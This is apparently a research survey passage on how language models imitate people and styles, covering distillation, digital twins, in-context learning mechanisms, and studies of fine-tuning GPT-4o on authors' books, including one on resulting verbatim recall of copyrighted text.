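Most of the 36 runs used a single random seed. In an exception to the average result, the DeepSeek student's identity claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points when it trained on Gemini's named imitations of Claude. The researchers measured identity only by the students' replies to 22 direct questions, each asked eight times. A model's answer to "who made you?" doesn't necessarily predict its other behaviour. Zhong found that a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time but did not adopt Claude's political positions. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five samples, whereas Sonnet 4 hedged every time. A specificity control on style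 therefore can't replace one on identity or opinions.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner and its accuracy

In 2023 many developers hoped that training a small open model on ChatGPT's answers would cheaply reproduce its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers from public sources. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers in blind comparisons rating about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

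The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched 83% of the time, so the imitator had little room to improve. But its style did not bring greater accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model fell from 20% to 15% after the broad imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on tests of coding and general knowledge did not improve either. Crowd workers had missed the errors because the answers were fluent, confident and well organised.

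This style comparison used the original LLaMA as its baseline, and that model often failed to follow instructions. Since many chatbots use lists and a confident tone, the scores don't separate ChatGPT's particular style from a generic assistant's. Scoring the imitators against a different chatbot's answers to the same prompts would have separated the two.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the format of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, closing 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from format. The test counts only exact matches, so a model trained to give short answers will score higher even if it has learned no new facts. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge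 it gained in pretraining, and that broadly matching ChatGPT would take a better base model or an enormous amount of imitation data.

Later work on distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs, has made the title's verdict too sweeping. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions prepared with its reasoning model R1, and the models became far better at competition mathematics. Worked solutions let a student model learn the intermediate steps as well as the tone of the final answer. The base models were also much stronger than the LLaMA models of 2023, so the data can't explain all of the improvement. The result fits the narrower finding from 2023 that imitation improves accuracy on tasks the training data covers well, but not the view that a student model learns only style.

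Distillation can pass on an ability that the training data does not seem to contain. In one of Anthropic's subliminal-learning experiments, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits by imitating a teacher, although its training included neither digits nor the outputs that stand for the digit classes. But the theorem requires the student and teacher to share starting weights, which a company copying a competitor's chatbot would not normally have.

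### Predicting one person's answers

Simulations of people can also score well while capturing little about the individual. *Mind the Gaps*, an August 2026 study of human simulation, describes how early researchers gave a model real people's demographic backgrounds and recovered the spread of opinion in many groups. They did not check whether the model matched individuals, and a model can get a group's opinions right while assigning them to the wrong members. "Digital twins" are meant to predict what a particular person would say.

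Early results were encouraging. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic information reached about 70%, so the interviews added roughly 15 points. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins were 71.72% accurate, which was 87.67% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. The study did not compare them with demographic-only versions.

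Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from privacy to hiring algorithms, and had GPT-4.1 answer as each person's digital twin. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average gap between person and twin by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers on a given outcome measures how well the twins reproduce the differences between people.

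| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, only 0.014 higher than the 0.734 it achieved without any information about the person. Giving it hundreds of the person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over giving it demographics, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

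The twins look better when judged by correlation. Peng and colleagues explain why with an example of two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. Personal data did improve the ordering, though a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the generic model (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Newer models did not solve the problem, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232.

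The two lines of research may disagree partly because their test questions differ. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Familiar tests can also inflate a model's score. The twins showed a strong "default effect", the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment that their training data probably described, but not in a newly designed one. The new studies are therefore the harder test of whether a twin matches its particular person, though interviews might still capture something that a long questionnaire misses.

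### Reproducing a way of thinking

A twin can predict someone's answers without reasoning as that person does. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from the papers of 217 AI researchers and uses 100 of them in its main experiments. For each paper, annotators extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from the introduction. A model received a researcher's earlier work and had to reason about a problem from that person's most recent topic. The change of topic was meant to keep the model from succeeding by copying favourite methods or phrases.

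Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated the results from 1 to 5 on five kinds of consistency with the researcher, including how they frame a problem and which approaches they avoid. The controls were a version with no research history and one with the history of a randomly chosen other researcher. These are the averages across the five ratings:

| Model | No history | Another researcher's history | Own history |
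|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.52 | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.18 | 4.10 | 4.22 |

Gu and colleagues treat the advantage of the right history over the wrong one as evidence that the models respond to the individual. That is fair, but the right history was hardly better than no history, and for Gemini it made no difference. Most of the gap arose because the wrong history made the output worse, as in the invented case of author B. The raw ratings also depend heavily on the model's general quality. GPT-5.1 with no history scored far higher than Llama with the researcher's own papers.

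Human judges were less generous. Three senior PhD students assessed 100 of GPT-5.1's attempts using the researcher's own history. They classed 51% as simple imitation of earlier work, 38% as failed attempts to transfer the researcher's thinking, 9% as unrelated to the researcher and 2% as successful transfers. Their agreement was only moderate. Gu and colleagues conclude that current models can imitate an individual's behaviour but can't yet reliably apply that person's way of thinking to a new problem.

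The ratings support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. However, a published introduction is an imperfect record of thought, because researchers write it after the work is done and revise it for colleagues and reviewers. There is also no human baseline to compare with the 2%, such as how often a close colleague of the researcher would succeed.

Fine-tuning did not close the gap. Gu and colleagues trained a single Qwen model on all the researchers, with a profile to identify each one. Its word overlap with the real introductions rose from 23.1 to 27.2 on a 100-point measure, but its average consistency rating fell from 3.52 to 2.87. The wording moved closer to the target while the substance got worse, as also happened with the ChatGPT imitators.

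### Swapping skill notes between documents

The same control can test what a system has learned about a document. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 500 collections of unfamiliar material, such as rulebooks and product manuals, with 1,899 tasks that depend on them. In their method, one copy of a model invents practice tasks about a document and another copy attempts them. Other copies study the failures and write notes, called "skills", on the rules and procedures that the attempts got wrong. The model later reads these notes alongside the document.

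GPT-4.1 solved 11.1% of the tasks without notes and 16.5% with them. The scores are low partly because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. The notes might have helped for a generic reason, such as reminding the model to check the required format. To test this, Si and colleagues replaced each document's notes with those for a randomly chosen document of a different type, and the model solved 12.5%. Mismatched notes therefore produced 1.4 points of the 5.4-point gain, and the other 4.0 points depended on having the right notes.

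The experiment had no repeated runs, and 1.4 points is only about 27 tasks, so the generic part could be partly chance. It also varied by type of task. On tasks that required applying a system of rules, GPT-4.1 solved 14.8% without notes, 13.5% with mismatched notes and 17.6% with the right ones. Because mismatched notes lowered the score there, the benefit of the right notes is 2.8 points over no notes and 4.1 over mismatched notes.

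GPT-4.1 used a different set of notes for each of the 500 document collections, with the same weights throughout, so its ability to use the notes was not specific to any one collection. It also did nearly as well, at 16.1%, with notes that GPT-5.1 had written.

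## How models adapt to examples in a prompt

Language models can use notes on an unfamiliar document because they adapt to the text in their prompt. This in-context learning is the main candidate for a general learning substrate, since one fixed network can adapt to a new author, format or rule whenever someone supplies new text. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines it broadly, as any use of earlier text to improve later predictions. This definition covers remembering a name, following worked examples and playing a role, so in-context learning may involve several mechanisms.

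### Three routes to the same answer

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a favourable review with no label. A model that answers "positive" may have copied the most recent or most frequent label. It may have used the examples only to recognise a task it knew from training. Or it may have learned from the examples which reviews go with which label. If the labels were "foo" and "bar", only a model that learned from the examples would reliably give the right answer.

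Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, describe recognition as a choice among things the model can already do. Adding up over all the tasks it knows,

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt).

For illustration, suppose the examples make it 95% likely that the task is judging sentiment. If the model would answer "positive" 90% of the time in that task and 10% of the time in any other, the overall probability of "positive" is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The examples matter mainly because they change p(task | prompt). Adding more examples can't make the model select a task that is missing from the sum.

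Some networks can go beyond this choice and learn a new mapping. Mao and colleagues describe work by Raventós and colleagues, who trained networks on linear functions. Networks trained on a small set of functions behaved as if they were choosing among them, while networks trained on a larger set could fit new ones. Garg and colleagues got networks to fit functions as complicated as decision trees from examples alone, but only when training had included functions of the same class. By analogy, a language model trained on thousands of authors might imitate a new one, as long as the new author differs from the others in familiar ways.

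### Induction heads and function vectors

Most language models have hundreds of attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified these heads by giving models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. They then measured how much of each head's attention went to the token that had followed the current token's first occurrence.

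Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them by running models on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and recording each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and put the recorded output of one head back in (a form of activation patching). The effect of that head is

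p(right answer with the recorded output) − p(right answer without it).

Todd and colleagues picked the ten attention heads with the largest average effect in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The sum of those heads' recorded outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

The prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, up →" shows how the two kinds of head differ. At the last arrow, an induction head finds the two earlier arrows and makes the words that followed them, "cold" and "short", more likely. Both are wrong, though they are the right kind of word. Function-vector heads also attend to "cold" and "short", but they pass on something closer to "give the opposite", which later layers apply to "up" to produce "down". If the prompt ended with "hot →" instead, copying "cold" from the first example would also give the right answer, so the output would not show which process produced it.

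A function vector can replace the examples. On six simple tasks, GPT-J was right 5.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the question and 57.5% of the time when Todd and colleagues added the task's vector. With shuffled examples, the vector raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. These figures include only questions that GPT-J had answered correctly with ten proper examples. The training text would have covered these tasks, which included naming capital cities and forming plurals, so the vector probably triggered a procedure GPT-J already had. The results are therefore good evidence that the model recognises tasks it already knows, but weak evidence that it learns new ones from the prompt.

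Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Switching off function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than switching off induction heads. In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads did about as little harm as switching off random heads, provided they spared the heads that scored highly as both types. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

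*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) found that switching off induction heads hurt performance a lot, mainly because the model stopped answering with the labels in the prompt. The overlap between induction heads and function vector heads may explain the disagreement, since induction heads also mattered in Yin and Steinhardt's tests until they excluded heads that were both kinds. The boundary between the two kinds may not be sharp, as *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which match abstract patterns and whose output works like a function vector.

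Yang, Cho and Inoue also distinguished heads that push the output towards the set of allowed labels from heads that pick the right label within the set. Removing the top 3% of the label-set heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the label-picking heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The label-set heads were much the same across seven datasets, while the label-picking heads varied widely. Models therefore seem to adapt to a prompt using some parts that serve many tasks and others that serve only a few.

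### Random and reversed labels

Researchers first separated these processes by changing the labels in the prompt. In 2022 Min and colleagues found that random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that the models recognised the task and mostly ignored the labels. In 2023 Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative". Very large models could eventually follow the reversed labels, but smaller ones could not. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that the ordinary answer is still correct in the random-label test, whereas reversed labels require the model to infer a new rule.

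Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversal on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B judged more than 90% of film reviews correctly without any examples. After eight reversed examples, its answers matched the reversed labels about 52% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot override the meaning of a label in models of this size. The main evidence given is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate could only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse. The 52% figure is real evidence, but it leaves open whether more examples would have completed the reversal, since one reversed example lowered accuracy on these reviews by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40.

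Other results suggest that small models can sometimes learn reversed labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all the models did so on some tasks, including Mamba models with fewer than 1.5 billion weights. Mamba has no attention heads, so some networks can learn in context without them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. We would expect this if adopting a persona mostly means recognising a familiar kind of character.

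Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a way to measure the pull of the examples and the pull of the words separately. They gave Qwen3 models 12 labelled sentences, once with natural labels and once with the same labels reversed. Their measure was the margin, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the model made the label that fitted the examples than the other label. A margin of 2 means about seven times more likely. The examples and the word's meaning pull in the same direction with natural labels and in opposite directions with reversed ones. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the part due to the examples, and half the difference is the part due to meaning. For the largest model these are

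(6.74 + 1.05) / 2 = 3.90 and (6.74 − 1.05) / 2 = 2.85.

| Model size (weights) | Margin, natural labels | Margin, reversed labels | Part due to examples | Part due to word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The smallest model learns something from the examples, and it fails the reversed-label test only because the labels' old meaning and the new evidence are nearly equal in strength and cancel out. Failing the test therefore shows that the old meaning is at least as strong as the new evidence, but doesn't show that the model cannot learn a new mapping.

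### Invented mappings

Labels with no relevant meaning avoid this conflict. In their main experiments, Gao and Gao used labels such as "foo" and "bar" in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They altered the models' internal activity and watched how the answers changed, to trace how the models used the examples. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers attach the category of each sentence to the label that follows it. When the model reaches the unlabelled sentence, about ninety heads in later layers compare its category with the stored ones and copy the label attached to the matching category. Together, these heads resemble an induction head that matches by category instead of by word.

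The lookup works poorly until a label in the prompt has appeared at least twice. Accuracy was about 20% with one example per label, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. Gao and Gao found an internal signal that marks repeated labels and switches the lookup on. In most text, copying a word after every arrow would be a mistake, so it makes sense for the lookup to stay off until there is a sign that the labels follow a rule.

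The models could sort sentences only by features they already represented in a usable form. They learned to separate animals from food, English from Spanish, and questions from statements. They never learned rules about the third letter of a word or about digits, however many examples they had. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing category information by hand, accuracy on such rules rose from 50% to 71%. Each mapping was new, but it relied on features learned in pretraining. The experiments covered short sentences and small models, and larger models may well have more usable features.

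Invented labels leave the sentences readable, so a model can recognise that it is judging sentiment and only has to learn the names of the two answers. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) made recognition harder by replacing a portion of the input vocabulary with unrelated words, so that every "school" might become "apple". The control version replaced each occurrence of "school" with a different random word, which left no rule to learn. Any improvement in performance on the consistent version therefore has to come from the examples in the prompt.

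The consistent cipher's advantage was usually small. With 20 scrambled Amazon reviews as examples, Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.3% of the time under the consistent cipher and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples, the gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.1. Most of the other gaps, across four datasets and several models, were 5 points or less, and two were slightly negative. A model with 70 billion weights did better overall but showed no larger gap. Even under the random cipher, accuracy was well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the unscrambled words must have helped a lot. The gap also doesn't prove that the models decoded the cipher. If "today" always stands in for "love", a model could learn that "today" goes with good reviews.

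### Examples that share a misleading pattern

Copying is easiest to detect when it gives the wrong answer. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompts designed to expose copying in OLMo3, an open model with versions of 7 and 32 billion weights. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. In each prompt, a shortcut fits all the examples or patterns the model has already learned, but fails on the final question.

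| Test | Examples in the prompt | Final question | Shortcut gives | Doing the task gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answer | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Reversed label | "a great movie" has the label "negative" | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Plausible claim | Claims that are obviously true or obviously false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |

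Wen and colleagues scored a model by whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. On the successive-answer test, the 32-billion-weight model scored 81% after reading 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. At the middle checkpoint, it always gave the next number in the sequence a higher probability than the right answer. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout, so they didn't reveal the drop. The smaller model copied more, and it stayed near 0% throughout pretraining on a letter-counting test where every example had the same answer.

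One test comes close to imitation. The prompt gave about 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler in the first person, such as the name of his dog, and asked the model who it was. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the larger model named him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that took a further step, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. A model can evidently recognise whom the prompt describes without reliably using what it knows about them.

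Noise in the scoring does not fully explain these swings. Wen and colleagues averaged over four random selections of examples and saw the same jumps when they measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. One further training step changed almost nothing, and merging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. They propose that circuits for shortcuts and circuits for the real task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data influences which ones dominate. In a small experiment, they chose training data that had favoured one or the other earlier in the run, and the model settled on the circuits that data had favoured. This supports a role for the data, but they tested only one task.

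No single mechanism seems to determine whether a model copies or does the task. With reversed labels, a checkpoint's success on one set of film reviews correlated only moderately (0.43) with its success on another, and hardly at all with its success on classifying topics. Wen and colleagues suggest that induction heads and function-vector heads are the likely mechanisms, but they measured only the models' answers, so the link remains a guess. The results show that evidence of learning in one checkpoint may not hold for the next, even when both look equally capable.

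### A style that belongs to nobody

When someone asks for a page in the style of Dickens, the model may only have to recognise him. His name, or a few typical lines, selects a style the model already learned in training. The ordinary writers whom Wang and colleagues studied are harder to recognise, but most people write like someone whose work is in the training data.

A model that imitates a famous author perfectly may have recognised the author rather than inferred the style from the prompt. An invented style makes this far less likely. A tester could make up rules after the model's training had ended, such as ending each paragraph with a question, drawing comparisons only with kitchen equipment and giving nobody a name. The prompt would contain passages that follow the rules but never state them. If the model then followed all the rules in a new passage, it could not have done so by recognising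 the author, because there isn't one.

The test would still need to control for copying. If the sample passages are all short and about the sea, the tester can ask for a long passage about a trial, so that reusing the samples' content and shape doesn't help. A second invented style with different rules would serve as the swapped target. Success would be strong evidence that the model had learned the combination of rules from the prompt. It would be weaker evidence that the model had learned the individual rules there, since it might already have learned them from other writing. Gao and Gao's results also suggest that a model may miss rules based on features it doesn't already represent.

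No published test of this kind seems to exist for prose style. The nearest work uses invented languages. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, short paragraphs containing nine made-up nouns. Some formed their plural with "-ka" and the rest were irregular. The models then had to supply plurals for six new nouns. o3-mini used "-ka" 75.6% of the time when five of the nine nouns were regular and 56.7% when three were. These rates are close to the share of plurals in the paragraphs that used "-ka" (75.5% and 59.2%). GPT-4o used "-ka" 41.7% of the time in the first case and 5.0% in the second.

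The same models did worse on an invented grammar, in which certain short words had to precede certain longer ones. After 24 example sentences, o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence it judged, and in many runs its explanation was that it accepted only exact matches with the examples. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences. It had identified the two classes of word but not which words belonged together. So o3-mini extended a pattern to new words in one task but only matched examples in the other. Ma and Xu also took their made-up nouns from published experiments on people, which may have been in the models' training data. A test of invented style would therefore need unpublished rules.

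## Imitating authors by prompting and by fine-tuning

Most research on literary imitation uses famous authors, not invented styles. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Expert readers clearly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI imitations after the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's works. It is much harder to establish what the fine-tuning changed.

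### The task and the readers

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the authors, who include Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. The brief for each author contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage. Writers had to cover the same events in the author's style and voice, in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human imitations. They had no time limit and were paid $75 per text.

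GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, and each wrote one text per author. All three date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the prompting results may not hold for current models.

In the second half of the study, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all of them living. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passage on which the test brief was based. In training, each copy wrote short passages to a brief, much as in the test, so it got practice at the task as well as exposure to the author's writing. Each copy then wrote one text, which was compared with the three human texts for that author.

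The same 28 writers served as expert readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees. Each reader saw a human text and an AI text, unlabelled and in random order. To judge quality, readers chose the better-written text. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the text closer to it in style and voice. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, for 10,920 judgments in total.

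### How far the verdict reversed

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the style comparison, experts chose the fine-tuned text about 74% of the time, so its odds were 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85. The odds for the human text were 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

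2.85 / 0.35 = 8.1.

This matches the published figure of 8.16, apart from rounding. It doesn't mean that experts chose the AI text eight times as often as the human one. They chose it a little under three times as often. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human writers. To turn one of these ratios (OR) back into the share of judgments that favoured the AI text, the formula is

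share = √OR / (1 + √OR).

For the experts' ratio of 0.16 on prompted text, this gives 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%. The table's other shares for prompted text come from the same formula.

| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
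| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The experts' reversal is large for style and modest for quality. The 95% confidence interval for the quality ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or between 52% and 63% of judgments. General readers' preferences did not reverse. They had no preference on the style of prompted text, already preferred its quality, and favoured the AI more after fine-tuning.

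General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict when they judged the style of prompted text. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts' was 0.58. The 51% may therefore reflect guesswork and mixed tastes more than a considered judgement that the human and AI texts were equally close to the author.

Readers of both kinds, taken together, preferred the fine-tuned text on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28, so a few easily imitated authors don't explain the result. But each author's result rests on a single AI text, which could have been unusually good or bad.

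*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, examined the reasons readers gave for their preferences. It included 131 general readers, and its percentages differ somewhat from those above. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. General readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a text was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. General readers may have liked the prompted texts because chatbots are good at clear, orderly prose.

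Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI texts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. Their surprise is good evidence that the imitations were convincing, but even an expert reader can't tell from a page how the model produced it.

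### Losing the chatbot voice

Fine-tuning made the texts much harder for automatic detectors to identify as AI writing. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30) and none of the human texts. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

The fine-tuned text also contained fewer clichés. To count them, Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude list possible clichés in each text, and two of the researchers kept only those they both recognised. The team estimated that clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection scores and experts' preferences for prompted text, and 1.3% after fine-tuning, which is indistinguishable from zero.

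These estimates explain less than they seem to. Pangram scored most human texts near 0 and most prompted texts near 1, so its score was nearly equivalent to whether a human or an AI had written the text. Going from 0 to 1 cut the odds that experts would choose a text for its style by a factor of 6.3, which is nearly the inverse of the odds ratio of 0.16 (1 / 0.16 = 6.25). The 16.4% therefore means roughly that clichés account for a sixth of the experts' preference for human writing. After fine-tuning, nearly all the texts scored near 0, which left very little variation for clichés to explain.

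One brief, based on the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, was about a man who comes out by email to everyone he knows. Prompted GPT-4o compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred a human writer's version and objected to the overwritten comparisons. The fine-tuned model called the replies "a turbocharged Like button". All three preferred its text to the same human version, mostly for its distinctive narrative voice.

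### What fine-tuning may have done

Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o a skill specific to each author. The best evidence comes from details that belong to one writer. The fine-tuned imitation of Junot Díaz mixed in Spanish slang and mentioned "fukú", the curse that runs through his novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*. An expert cited the word as a reason for preferring the imitation. But the novel was probably in the model's pretraining data too, so the word could have come from either pretraining or fine-tuning.

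The second possibility is elicitation, meaning that fine-tuning only made an existing ability easier to reach. GPT-4o may already have been able to write like Díaz, but its training as a polite assistant may have kept the ability from showing under ordinary prompting. The next section describes a formal measure of elicitation that can help distinguish it from teaching.

Fine-tuning may also have merely removed the assistant's default style. Each AI text was compared with another person's pastiche rather than the author's own work, so it only had to be closer to the author's style than the pastiche was. A model that no longer sounded like a chatbot might win by writing good literary prose that didn't resemble any particular author's.

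Some of the evidence favours this third explanation. The experts' verdicts on style and quality had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted texts, but only 0.39 for fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that signs of AI writing had counted against the prompted texts on both style and quality, and that experts could judge the two separately once those signs were gone.

The general readers' preferences are harder to explain this way. They had liked the quality of the chatbot's prose but liked the fine-tuned prose more. Fine-tuning must have added something that appealed to them, although training on any well-edited fiction might have done the same.

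Experts chose the fine-tuned text 74% of the time for style but only 58% of the time for quality. This is some evidence that the model learned something specific to the author, because generic good prose should have improved quality at least as much as style. However, the human writers may have been better at writing than at mimicry, which would make them easier to beat on style. All three explanations could also be partly right.

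### Why corpus size settles little

Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relationship between the size of an author's corpus and either how often readers preferred the fine-tuned text or how much fine-tuning improved on prompting. The training data included two books by Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. If fine-tuning teaches a skill from scratch, more of an author's writing should produce a better imitation.

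We would expect this result if fine-tuning released an existing ability or removed the chatbot manner, since either might take only a modest amount of text. We would also expect it if the model learned each style from scratch and had learned most of it by the end of the first book. Even two books of ordinary length contain at least 100,000 words, so none of the models had a small corpus, and the comparison can't show what happens when examples are scarce.

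The training schedule also reduced the differences between authors. The model went through the books once for Murakami, Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro and Salman Rushdie, who have written a lot, and three times for everyone else. With only 30 authors and one text for each, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.35 in either direction.

A better test would vary the amount of training text from a single author. Researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 passages by the same novelist and have readers rate the results. If ratings rose sharply after 10 passages, that would suggest fine-tuning had elicited a skill the model already had or changed its manner. A long, steady rise would suggest that fine-tuning had taught the model the skill.

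### Recalling books by other authors

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Murakami's novels alone, then tested the models on 51 copyrighted books by 32 other authors. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall within runs of five or more words the model reproduced exactly.

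Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged about 7% across all the books. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on the other authors' books. GPT-4o reached 92% on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and the longest continuous passage copied from any book was more than 460 words. When Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' outputs with unrelated books, coverage was about 11%, so chance explains only a small part of the result.

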